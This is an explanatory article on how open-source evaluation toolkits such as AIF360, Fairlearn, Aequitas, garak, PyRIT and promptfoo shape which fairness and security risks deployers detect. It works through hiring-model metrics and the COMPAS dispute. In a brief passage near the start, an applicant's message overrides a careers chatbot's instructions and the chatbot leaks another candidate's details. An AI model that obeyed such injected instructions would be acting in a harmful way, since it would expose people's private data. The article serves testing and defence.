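# How the choice of open-source evaluation toolkit shapes the risks deployers detect

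## What an evaluation toolkit does and who relies on it

An evaluation toolkit is reusable software that tests an AI system and reports the results. Many toolkits are free and open source, which makes them a natural first choice for deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, whether or not they built them. Fairness toolkits compare how a system treats different groups of people. Red-teaming toolkits attack a language model, or an application that uses one, and count how often the attacks succeed.

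A company that hires several hundred people a year might use a model to score every application, with recruiters reading only those above a cutoff. It might also have a chatbot on its careers page to answer applicants' questions about pay and deadlines. If the scoring model rejects suitable women more often than suitable men, someone has to sort hundreds of decisions by sex and compare the rates to detect it. The chatbot can cause harm in a single conversation. For example, an applicant might type an instruction that overrides the company's own and receive another candidate's details, a weakness that thousands of polite exchanges would not reveal.

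A fairness toolkit analyzes a table of past decisions, while a red-teaming toolkit needs a live connection to the chatbot so it can send it messages. A company that ran only one of them would have a report on either the system that made the decisions or the chatbot, but not both.

### The steps of an evaluation

The company follows the same steps with either kind of toolkit. It chooses a risk, chooses test data or attacks, runs the system, scores each output, combines the scores, compares the result with a threshold and writes a report. Each step involves a decision, and the toolkit uses a default setting, test set, metric or threshold unless the user chooses another.

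Fairness toolkits leave the choice of risk mostly to the user. Fairlearn, a Python package that began at Microsoft, requires the data scientist to specify which groups might be harmed. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which came out of IBM, requires more input. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues explained in *AI Fairness 360* (2018) that the user names the columns that hold characteristics such as sex or race, the values that mark the historically advantaged group, and the outcome that counts as favourable. A company that enters sex but forgets disability will get a correct report about sex and no results on disability. With garak, a scanner maintained by the chipmaker NVIDIA, the default settings determine which risks are tested. The user names a target model (the model or application under test) and the software runs every active probe, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Each probe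 is a module that sends prompts meant to provoke one kind of failure.

It has also picked the attacks, since each probe comes with its own prompts or a method of generating them. For the scoring model, the company has to find its own test data, most obviously from its past applicants. AIF360 includes loaders for seven well-known datasets, such as census incomes and German credit records, but these are only useful for learning the tool and provide no evidence about this company's hiring.

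Running the system involves two settings that are easy to overlook. The first is the cutoff for turning scores into decisions. The audit package Aequitas (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, *Aequitas*, 2018) counts yes-or-no decisions, so a model that rates people from 0 to 100 needs a cutoff before the audit can start, and moving the cutoff changes the counts. The second is the number of answers to collect for each prompt, which matters because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. By default, garak collects five. If a fault appears in one out of fifty answers, five answers will miss it about 90% of the time.

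The toolkit then scores each output. For the scoring model, it compares each decision with some record of whether the applicant was suitable. For the chatbot, it uses a judge, which is a rule, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. NVIDIA calls a judge a "detector", and each garak probe specifies which detectors to use, so most users will never choose one.

Fairness toolkits give users the most freedom in combining scores. The first version of AIF360 had more than 71 metrics, which Bellamy and colleagues defended by arguing that no single metric suits every context. That is a fair defence, but it leaves a small company with many metrics and no obvious way to choose among them. Garak uses a fixed, simple calculation that gives a failure rate for each probe and detector.

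The pass mark varies just as much. The guide *Aequitas* describes a web version of that tool in which the user sets a "disparity intolerance", the largest gap between groups they will accept. NVIDIA's scanner, garak, prints FAIL if even one attempt produces the unwanted behaviour. The way a report presents results can also mislead. A garak result of 840/840 means that all 840 answers seemed acceptable. At five answers per prompt, that is 168 different attacks, though a manager might read it as 840.

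### The counts behind the scores

Suppose the company checks the scoring model against 200 past applicants and somehow knows which of them were suitable for the job. The numbers are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, model advanced them (true positives) | 30 | 40 |
| Suitable, model rejected them (false negatives) | 20 | 10 |
| Unsuitable, model advanced them (false positives) | 10 | 10 |
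| Unsuitable, model rejected them (true negatives) | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of suitable people the model advances, which is 30 of 50 women (60%) and 40 of 50 men (80%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it advances, which is 10 of 50 in both groups (20%). Precision is the share of advanced people who were suitable, which is 30 of 40 women (75%) and 40 of 50 men (80%). The selection rate, which Aequitas calls "predicted prevalence", is the share of the whole group the model advances, which is 40% for women and 50% for men. An auditor who checked only the false positive rate would find no difference between women and men.

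A company usually learns how well the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. It can still calculate the selection rate, which needs only the decisions, and perhaps precision. It cannot calculate the true or false positive rate unless it finds a substitute for the missing outcomes, such as a recruiter's second opinion.

The basic measure for the chatbot is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. If the company sets 50 goals, such as extracting another candidate's address, and the judge counts 6 as achieved, the ASR is 12%. The ASR depends on the judge as much as on the chatbot. The failure rate in a garak report is similar, but it is calculated over individual answers instead of goals.

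### Makers and maintainers

Six toolkits come up most often in this field.

| Toolkit | Maker | First release | Present maintainer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | IBM | September 2018 | LF AI Foundation project | Measure and reduce bias in datasets and models |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft Research | 2018 | Independent community | Compare a model's results across groups; reduce gaps |
| Aequitas | University of Chicago | 2018 | Open-source project with authors at Feedzai and Carnegie Mellon | Audit yes-or-no decisions for bias |
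| garak | Leon Derczynski | 2023 | NVIDIA and outside contributors | Scan language models for many known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft AI Red Team | 2024 | Microsoft | Build attacks, including multi-turn ones |
| promptfoo | Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo | Company founded 2024 | OpenAI | Test prompts and attack language-model applications |

The three fairness projects are not equally well maintained. IBM handed AIF360 over to the LF AI Foundation in 2020, and the foundation's *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020) presented the move as a step towards vendor-neutral governance. Releases then slowed. The last one listed in piwheels' *aif360* is version 0.6.1, from 8 April 2024, and the AI Fairness 360 package page still showed that version as the newest in October 2026. People still install the toolkit. Cloudsmith's *aif360* listed 8,384 downloads a week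 in March 2026, although automated installations tend to inflate such figures.

Fairlearn is the most active of the three. The piwheels page *fairlearn* lists version 0.13.0 in October 2025 and 0.14.0 on 7 June 2026. According to Fairlearn's *About Us*, the researcher Miro Dudik started the package to accompany a paper on an algorithm for making classifiers fairer. When the team talked to practitioners, it found that few needed the algorithm and many first needed a way to measure unfairness. Measurement became a core part of the package, which left Microsoft's control in 2021.

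The evidence on whether Aequitas is still maintained is mixed. Snyk's *aequitas* dates version 1.0.0 to 30 January 2024, and the project's package page still offered that version in May 2026. The code index ecosyste.ms recorded a change to the repository on 16 January 2026, but it also recorded an automated check from August 2025 that found no activity in the previous 90 days and 43 known security vulnerabilities. *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) lists two of the original authors, who remain involved from new posts. Bellamy and colleagues noted in 2018 that the licence ruled out commercial use, but Aequitas now has the permissive MIT licence, which allows it.

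Dormancy probably matters little for the core of a fairness audit, because a true positive rate is the same fraction in 2026 as in 2018. The likelier trouble is that the software no longer installs cleanly or has security holes. Dormancy matters more for an attack library, the collection of adversarial prompts or prompt-generating methods that a red-teaming toolkit can run, because developers train newer models to resist published attacks and attackers move on to others. The attack library in garak seems well maintained. Version 0.18.0, current on 5 December 2026, had more than 190 probes.

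PyRIT requires more of its users. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, counted it among the most widely adopted frameworks, together with garak, promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval. They also complained that an operator has to know which attacks suit the target and how to configure and combine the components that transform prompts. All three work for Dreadnode, which makes a competing product, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but their description seems right. An expert who assembles an attack piece by piece knows which pieces are missing, while someone who runs a single garak command with its defaults may not know what the test leaves out.

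The largest change of 2026 was OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) describes the company as a 2024 start-up. By April, according to the project's code page, Promptfoo was part of OpenAI and would stay open source under the MIT licence. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directed developers to it in August, and in November Cankurt's *Promptfoo* still listed a free core and a paid tier.

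OpenAI, which sells language models, now owns a popular tool for testing them, including its competitors' models. The licence lets anyone copy the code and continue the project independently, which limits the harm if OpenAI stops developing the tool. It offers less protection against a quiet change to a default setting, because most users take the version OpenAI publishes. OpenAI has promised to keep building the open-source project, and the worry is about its incentives rather than anything it has done to the tests.

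The available figures give only a rough idea of who relies on these tools. OpenAI says more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies use promptfoo, but promptfoo also does ordinary quality testing of prompts, and the figure does not separate companies that use it for that from companies that use it to attack their own applications. Some deployers may also rely on a toolkit indirectly. NVIDIA's *garak* mentions that many companies have built products on the scanner, so a deployer could buy a commercial security test shaped by the choices built into garak without knowing it.

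### Three ways to miss a risk

A clean report can mean that the system is sound, but the report may look the same if the tool has no test for the risk, if the test is off by default, or if the test ran and gave a wrong result.

The careers chatbot might give good answers to people who write fluent English and poor ones to everybody else, which Fairlearn calls a quality-of-service harm. A scan made up of attack prompts would miss this because it has no groups of users to compare. A fairness toolkit can measure it, but only after somebody has graded the answers and recorded who received them. Tools of the same kind can also differ in what they test. Jesus and colleagues, who develop Aequitas, compared it with its rivals and listed it as having no support for regression, the prediction of a quantity. AIF360 and Fairlearn both support it to some extent. If the company also used a model to propose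 starting salaries, choosing Aequitas would leave that model without a suitable test.

A test that is off by default is easier to recover, but only if someone knows it exists. A garak user can print the full list of probes, where a "Zzz" symbol marks the inactive ones, and turn on any that look relevant, but the plain scan command runs without anyone having to read that list. Worked examples in fairness toolkits create a milder form of the same problem. The quick-start code for Aequitas plots the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the selection rate. The package also calculates precision, which differed between women and men in the table above, but an analyst who copies the example will not see it in the chart.

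Errors of judgement are the hardest to notice because the test did run. Suppose the chatbot reveals a candidate's home address in a roundabout phrase and the judge passes the answer as harmless. A busy reviewer would naturally open the scanner's "hit log", which lists the attempts it counted as failures. The reviewer can find false alarms there, but the missed address is only in the much longer record of every attempt, among the answers that really were harmless.

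An audit of the scoring model can go wrong in the same way, even with no language model involved. Suppose the company's record of who was suitable comes from managers who underrated women, and it wrongly lists as unsuitable 10 of the 20 suitable women the model rejected. The measured true positive rate for women is then 30 out of 40, or 75%, against 80% for men. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, even though the toolkit's arithmetic is correct.

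## How fairness toolkits calculate bias, and what they leave out

AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas all start with the four counts from the hiring example, which are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people who were advanced or rejected. They can still produce different results for the same decisions because they compare different groups and combine the gaps between groups in different ways.

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
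|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One dataset of true outcomes and one of the model's decisions | True outcomes, decisions and at least one column of group labels | One table with a score, at least one group column and, for error rates, the true outcome |
| Groups | Those the user lists as privileged or unprivileged | Every value in the column, or every combination if there are several columns | Every value, one column at a time |
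| Default comparison | Unprivileged against privileged | Widest gap between any two groups | Each group against the largest |
| Shown first | Five metrics side by side (web demo) | Demographic parity (user guide) | Six measures (command-line report) |
| Uncertainty | No intervals in the main metrics class | Confidence intervals on request | Significance tests in the Python functions |

### Inputs and groups

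Aequitas is the best fit for a company that has no outcomes for rejected applicants, because it needs true outcomes only to calculate error rates. Fairlearn's demographic parity functions ignore true outcomes but still require them as the first argument, so a user without them has to supply a filler column. AIF360's main metric class, `ClassificationMetric`, needs one dataset with true outcomes and another with predictions, while a simpler class that Bellamy and colleagues describe needs only one dataset.

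How a toolkit compares groups can determine whether a user sees a gap. Suppose 200 white, 100 Asian and 100 Black people apply, and the model advances 100, 65 and 35 of them. An AIF360 user who lists white applicants as privileged and the other two groups as unprivileged gets a difference of zero, because the software pools the unprivileged groups and half of those 200 people advanced, the same rate as for white applicants. Fairlearn takes the widest gap between any two groups, which is 30 percentage points. Aequitas divides each group's rate by that of the largest group, giving 1.3 for Asian applicants and 0.7 for Black applicants. Both fall outside the band of 0.8 to 1.25 that Aequitas' *Understanding Output* treats as fair. The AIF360 user could find the same gaps by comparing one group at a time, but only if they thought to do so.

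Naming the groups lets AIF360 show the direction of a gap. A negative difference in selection rates means the unprivileged group was selected less often. Fairlearn's single number has no direction, so the user has to check each group's results to learn which had the lower rate.

Aequitas's default reference group can cause its report to flag the group that the model treats better. If most of the company's applicants were women, women would become the reference group. The model misses 40% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men, so men would have a ratio of 0.5 and the report would list men as the group without parity. Users can choose another reference group in a configuration file.

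### The formulas

The demographic parity formulas come from Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, and the equalized odds formula from the current page for Fairlearn's function:

- Demographic parity difference = highest selection rate − lowest selection rate
- Demographic parity ratio = lowest selection rate ÷ highest selection rate
- Equalized odds difference = the larger of (highest true positive rate − lowest true positive rate) and (highest false positive rate − lowest false positive rate)

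A model with no gaps scores 0 on the differences and 1 on the ratio. In the hiring example, the selection rates were 40% for women and 50% for men, so the difference is 0.10 and the ratio is 0.80. The true positive rates were 60% and 80% and the false positive rates were equal, which makes the equalized odds difference 0.20. With three or more groups, the true positive and false positive gaps used to calculate the equalized odds difference may come from different pairs of groups.

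Aequitas reports ratios, which magnify gaps between small rates. If a model missed 2% of suitable men and 4% of suitable women, the difference would be two percentage points, but the ratio would be 2.0 and Aequitas would flag the model as unfair.

Toolkits sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives "statistical parity" as another name for demographic parity, and AIF360 uses it that way too. In Aequitas's command-line report, "Statistical Parity" compares each group's share of all the people selected, which Saleiro and colleagues call the predicted positive rate. A group can fail this test just because it is small. Aequitas's sample data, which contains scores from the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, covers 5,819 men and 1,395 women. If a model selected the same percentage of each, the ratio of women's share to men's would still be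 0.24.

The Aequitas report opens with an overall verdict, and the model counts as fair only if it passes every measure. One measure compares the number of people selected from each group, so a company with 700 male and 300 female applicants that advanced both groups at the same rate would get "unfair" unless someone had removed that measure. The report also includes a measure that compares selection rates, called "Impact Parity".

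### When two gaps cancel

Equalized odds concerns two rates, so a toolkit needs some way to turn two gaps into one number. Fairlearn returns the larger gap by default. AIF360 has a function that does the same for its two named groups, but it also offers the average odds difference, one of four metrics that Bellamy and colleagues used to test their methods for reducing bias. AIF360 defines it as follows:

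Average odds difference = [(unprivileged false positive rate − privileged false positive rate) + (unprivileged true positive rate − privileged true positive rate)] ÷ 2

Suppose group 1, the privileged group, has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, and group 2 has 0.70 and 0.30. The false positive gap is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 and the true positive gap is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. AIF360's average odds difference is the mean of these two gaps, which is 0. Fairlearn ignores the signs and returns the larger gap, 0.10.

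In group 2, the model rejects more of the suitable candidates and advances more of the unsuitable ones. In a more extreme case, the true positive and false positive rates are 0.90 and 0.10 for group 1, and both are 0.50 for group 2. The model classifies nine in ten people in group 1 correctly and does no better than chance in group 2, but the average odds difference is still 0. Fairlearn's result is 0.40.

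AIF360's documentation describes the metric as a relaxed version of equalized odds and adds that "a value of 0 indicates equality of odds". The example shows that this is wrong. The average of a group's true and false positive rates is the selection rate it would have if exactly half its members were suitable. The metric therefore compares these hypothetical selection rates between groups, which makes it closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. A GitHub user complained in April 2024 that the toolkit misrepresented the metric, and the complaint was still open in AIF360's *Issues* a month later.

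Fairlearn's developers noticed the problem when a contributor proposed adding the same metric. In the discussion, Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, Miro Dudik pointed out that AIF360 allowed the two gaps to cancel. Another participant was "very surprised", since the point of looking at two rates is to keep them separate. The developers settled on an option that averages the absolute gaps and kept the larger gap as the default. AIF360 has an equivalent, the average odds error, which gives 0.10 in the first example. AIF360 users can therefore get the right answer if they pick the right one of several similarly named functions.

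The signed version also appears outside AIF360. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* uses the same formula and describes results between −0.1 and 0.1 as acceptable, so the coin-tossing model would pass. Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model* includes a comment that the package relies on AIF360 for its more complicated metrics, and the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* lists AIF360's documentation among its resources.

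### The makers' reply

When a particular metric is criticized, toolkit makers reply that no metric suits every context, the same argument IBM used to defend its long list. Bellamy and colleagues added that users should draw on subject expertise and consider their own worldview when choosing. Fairlearn's developers similarly warn that a metric isn't suitable for a given case just because it is common. They advise first identifying the harms that real people could suffer, then choosing a measurement based on those harms.

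They are right about the choice between metrics, which can conflict mathematically. A lender worried about wrongly refusing loans and a court worried about wrongly detaining people should not have to use the same metric. But the reply does not excuse a metric that fails to measure what its documentation says it measures, and it assumes that users can choose. IBM's experience suggests that many cannot. Early mock-ups of AIF360's web demo asked people to pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so they changed the demo to show five metrics at once, with colours marking the range considered fair.

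A fixed display was probably sensible, but it means the designers choose the metrics for most beginners. Fairlearn's user guide starts with demographic parity, and an example in Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* starts with the selection rate. A beginner who stops there will not see whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

### Small groups and chance

None of the headline numbers so far shows how much of a gap could be due to chance. The hiring example had only 50 suitable women and 50 suitable men, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap in true positive rates runs from about 2 to 38 points. The interval for the 10-point gap in selection rates runs from about −4 to 24 points, so the company could not rule out that the model advances women and men at the same rate.

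Fairlearn can estimate confidence intervals for its metrics by bootstrapping. The software draws many new datasets from the original one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the metric each time. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* suggests that around 100 draws give reasonable estimates. The option was added in *v0.10.0* and is off unless the user sets the number of draws and the limits of the interval. The ready-made equalized odds function does not offer it. Bootstrapping cannot correct for unrepresentative data, which Fairlearn's developers expect to cause the most trouble in practice.

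Aequitas has functions that test whether each gap between groups is statistically significant at the 5% level. By default, they show true or false instead of the p-value, so users can't see how close a result was to the threshold. AIF360's main metrics class has dozens of methods, but none returns a confidence interval. EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* describes a newer toolkit designed to address this problem with bootstrapped confidence intervals and significance tests for the gaps.

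An example in Fairlearn's user guide shows, apparently by accident, how a bias score can depend on very few people. The example has 18 people in three groups and an equalized odds difference of 1.0, the worst possible score. Just three people produce that score. Group "a" has two people whose true outcome is negative, and the model wrongly selects both. Group "b" has one such person, whom the model correctly rejects. The false positive rates are therefore 100% and 0%.

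Fairlearn's default also makes large gaps more likely as the number of groups grows. If a model had the same 40% chance of selecting each person, regardless of group, and each group had 50 people, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 8 percentage points between two groups. With ten groups, the widest gap would average about 21 points. A company's score could therefore get worse if it added more detailed ethnic categories, even if the model stayed the same.

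The simplest way to prevent false alarms about small groups is to leave those groups out, but this is also the least satisfactory remedy, because the people in them are then not audited. Aequitas's charts have an optional minimum group size, and Critical Data's *Equalized Odds (Fairness Analysis)*, the manual for another bias detector, advises against using equalized odds when groups have fewer than ten people each. It would be better to report the wide uncertainty interval and collect more data.

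### Intersecting groups

A model can look fair by sex and fair by race while treating some combinations of the two differently. Suppose it screens 100 applicants from each of four groups and advances 60% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of Black men and 60% of Black women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. Aequitas builds its groups from one column at a time, so it would show no gap unless the analyst first created a column that combined sex and race.

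Fairlearn creates the combinations automatically when the user supplies both columns, so it would find the 20-point gap. AIF360 users can define a combined group by hand. AIF360 also has several metrics for combined groups, including one that compares all combinations at once and another that searches for badly treated subgroups, but users have to know about these metrics to run them.

Combining attributes can leave very few people in each group. The COMPAS sample has six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands, which makes 36 groups. Its 18 Native American people would be split among six of these, an average of three per group. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* therefore recommends showing the number of people next to every result. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If an analyst tested 35 groups against a reference at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about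 two significant gaps.

Measuring bias sometimes requires accounting for factors other than protected characteristics. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Of 85 departments, only four showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. Fairlearn's "control features" address this by comparing groups separately within each department or type of job. They need careful handling because the split may itself reflect discrimination. If a company steered women towards its most competitive jobs, controlling for the job could make the gap disappear.

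### Missing group data

None of the three toolkits can do the calculations above without data on which group each person belongs to, and many companies do not collect that data or cannot require applicants to provide it. If some applicants leave a question about gender blank, the analyst can drop them or treat them as a separate group. Either way, the analyst cannot tell how the model treated the women among them.

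Critical Data's manual directs users without group labels to "unsupervised" methods. One of these, HBAC, sorts similar records into clusters and looks for clusters where the model makes unusually many mistakes. It could find, for example, that the hiring model does badly on people with long career breaks. Someone would still have to check whether those people were mostly women, so the method cannot replace a comparison by sex.

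### More than two outcomes

Suppose the company's model sorts applicants into three piles: interview, reserve list and reject. For women the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%, and for men they are 30%, 45% and 25%. An analyst who counts only an interview as a favourable outcome will find no gap. If the reserve list also counts, the gap is 25 percentage points.

AIF360's main metrics class accepts only favourable and unfavourable labels. In May 2024, its public issue list contained several unanswered questions about data with more than two categories, some over a year old. Aequitas is also limited to yes-or-no classification. Fairlearn is more flexible because its `MetricFrame` can apply almost any measure to each group, including accuracy over several categories or the average error in a predicted salary. EquiBoots also handles predicted quantities. Users of any of these toolkits still have to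 decide which outcomes are worse for the people concerned.

### Errors in the labels

The earlier example of managers who underrated women showed how wrong labels can shrink a gap. No toolkit can detect this from the table alone, because a suitable woman wrongly labelled unsuitable looks the same in the data as a woman who is unsuitable. Fairlearn's guide warns that labels with historical bias may have little value. It suggests demographic parity where the data contains known biases, because that metric does not use the labels.

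Aequitas now includes a method that flips some of the labels in a model's training data to correct for suspected errors. This produces a different model, but it doesn't give an auditor evidence about which labels were wrong. Having people reassess a random sample of applicants without seeing the first decision would be more useful, though it would cost more than running any of the toolkits.

### Harm outside the decision

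A table of decisions contains only people who applied. If a company's job advertisement never reached older workers, or its online form did not work with a screen reader, the people excluded will not appear in the counts. The counts also do not show whether rejected applicants had a way to appeal.

The metrics also leave out the later effects of a decision. Fairlearn's guide gives an example from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The hiring satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen group then performs worse, and its poor record could count against its members in the next round. Equalized odds might reveal the careless selection, but only if the company had reliable labels.

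Bellamy and colleagues acknowledged that AIF360's metrics, which mostly concern who receives which benefits, do not capture the full scope of fairness. They mentioned compensation for people already harmed as future work. None of the three toolkits tests for these harms, and more metrics of the same kind would not help. The company would need to study who applies, what happens after the decision and how it handles complaints.

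### Generated text

The careers chatbot is also a problem for these toolkits because it produces sentences instead of decisions. AIF360's designers wrote in 2018 that others could extend the software to unstructured data, and Jesus and colleagues made a similar point about Aequitas in 2024, but both toolkits still work mainly with tabular data. *Average odds difference metric*, part of the documentation for IBM's commercial platform, covers generative AI only when the model's task is to classify text. The metric would apply to a chatbot that labels messages as urgent or routine, but not to one that gives advice about pay.

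One solution is to grade the answers, as described earlier, and use Fairlearn to compare the average grades for answers to fluent and second-language writers. The result depends on the graders, who may themselves judge some applicants' questions less charitably.

Another approach is to send the chatbot pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail such as a name or a pronoun, and compare the answers. LangFair, an open-source package from the American health company CVS Health, automates this for a deployer's own prompts and also measures toxic language and stereotypes. Deployers can use the pairs to test for bias without knowing anything about real users. However, the pairs cover only the differences that someone thought to include. Changing "he" to "she", for example, does not reproduce the way an applicant writes in a second language.

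### What comparisons of the tools cover

Published comparisons give deployers little help with these gaps. Bellamy and colleagues compared AIF360 with seven earlier libraries, mainly on whether each could reduce bias as well as detect it. Five could only detect bias, while Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison could also reduce it. The IBM team presented AIF360 as a way to unify these efforts in one package.

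Jesus and colleagues compared their own package, Aequitas Flow, with AIF360, Fairlearn and the original Aequitas on 11 functions. Counting partial support, Aequitas Flow had ten of the functions, Fairlearn eight, AIF360 seven and the original Aequitas four. Aequitas Flow was therefore the most complete package, but on criteria its own developers chose.

The criteria suit researchers who build models better than companies that want to check one, though the individual entries may well be accurate. Seven of the 11 functions concern building, repairing or selecting models. The other four are group metrics, yes-or-no classification, regression and charts. The original Aequitas came last largely because it only audited models, which may be all a deployer can do with a model it bought. No row covers confidence intervals, intersecting groups, missing group labels or generated text, so a company could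 pick the package with the most functions and still not know whether it would detect the harms described above.

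## Why fairness metrics disagree about the same system

A company can get opposite answers about whether a system is fair even from a single toolkit, because some fairness metrics conflict mathematically. Suppose the hiring model screens 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them suitable, and 100 from group B, 20 of them suitable. Its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20% in both groups. It therefore advances 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people from group A, and 16 suitable and 16 unsuitable people from group B.

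Equalized odds holds exactly, so Fairlearn's equalized odds difference is 0. But the selection rates are 50% in group A and 32% in group B, so the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.64, well outside the range that Aequitas treats as fair. Precision is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so recruiters would find that half the people the model advanced from group B were unsuitable. All these results are correct, although only the first indicates that the system treats the groups equally.

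The company could try to close one of the gaps by changing how the model treats group B. The table shows how the other figures change when the true positive rate stays at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People advanced | 50 | 32 | 20 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 42.5% |
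| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |

Equalizing precision lowers group B's selection rate to 20%, which worsens the impact ratio. Selecting both groups at the same rate would mean advancing 34 unsuitable people from group B.

### Base rates and the impossibility results

The conflict comes from the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that is suitable (0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B). Let TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. For every 100 people in a group, the model advances 100 × p × TPR suitable people and 100 × (1 − p) × FPR unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of suitable people advanced by the number of unsuitable people advanced gives:

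precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [TPR ÷ FPR]

For group A, the right-hand side is 1 × 4 = 4, or four suitable people for each unsuitable one. For group B, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1, or one suitable person for each unsuitable one.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote the same identity with the false positive rate on the left:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

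If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, they have different false positive rates. This is Chouldechova's impossibility result. It applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, including a human recruiter's, so retraining the model cannot remove the conflict.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, because the first factor is then the same for both groups. It also disappears if the model makes no mistakes, and for yes-or-no decisions it is enough to avoid false positives. A model that never advanced an unsuitable person would have a precision of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. If it missed some suitable people, it could miss the same share in each group.

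Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: if the model gives some people in a group a score of 0.7, 70% of them should turn out to be suitable.
- Balance for the positive class: suitable people should have the same average score in both groups.
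- Balance for the negative class: unsuitable people should have the same average score in both groups.

A model can meet all three criteria only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, and suitable people average 0.8 in both. Unsuitable people must then average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. With these base rates, that gap disappears only if every suitable person scores 1 and every unsuitable person scores 0.

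When base rates are equal, the company could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that would not help it choose between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model that nearly meets all three conditions must nearly fit one of the two exceptions.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict is COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending whose scores Aequitas uses as sample data. In 2016, ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated.

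Chouldechova analyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants and found support for both sides. Of these defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times as high as the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which widened the gap. Some critics argued that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and that 7 was more suitable, but a large gap in error rates remained at 7.

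ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed mainly over values. ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend and could wrongly be labeled high-risk, while Northpointe's matters most to a judge deciding how far to trust a rating. Neither side had miscalculated, and a larger sample would not have settled which measure should take priority.

How a rating is used helps settle which fairness metric matters most. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which defendants rated high risk get a longer sentence. If the rating adds one year, then among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups, in years, equals the difference in their false positive rates. That is a strong reason to care about error rates when the rating leads to punishment. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help avoiding crime, and people wrongly rated low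 risk miss out on that help.

In a disagreement over measurement, by contrast, two analysts want to know the same quantity but get different estimates, so better data or a better method can show whose estimate is closer. COMPAS also had a measurement problem, because the data counted new arrests, not new crimes. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% came from policing. The identity would still hold for the recorded outcomes, but both sides would have been calculating error rates from faulty labels.

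### When small gaps are acceptable

Few companies need their metrics to be exactly equal across groups, and the impossibility results are less restrictive when small differences are allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of base rates, error rates and precision that would keep two groups within a chosen tolerance on all three fairness metrics. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, they found 199,314. At 5 points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites findings of this kind to argue that impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

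Even a tolerance of 5 percentage points would leave the hiring model with lower precision for group B than for group A. If its true positive rate for group B rose to 85% and its false positive rate fell to 15%, it would advance 17 suitable and 12 unsuitable people from group B. Its precision for that group would be 59%, still far below the 80% for group A.

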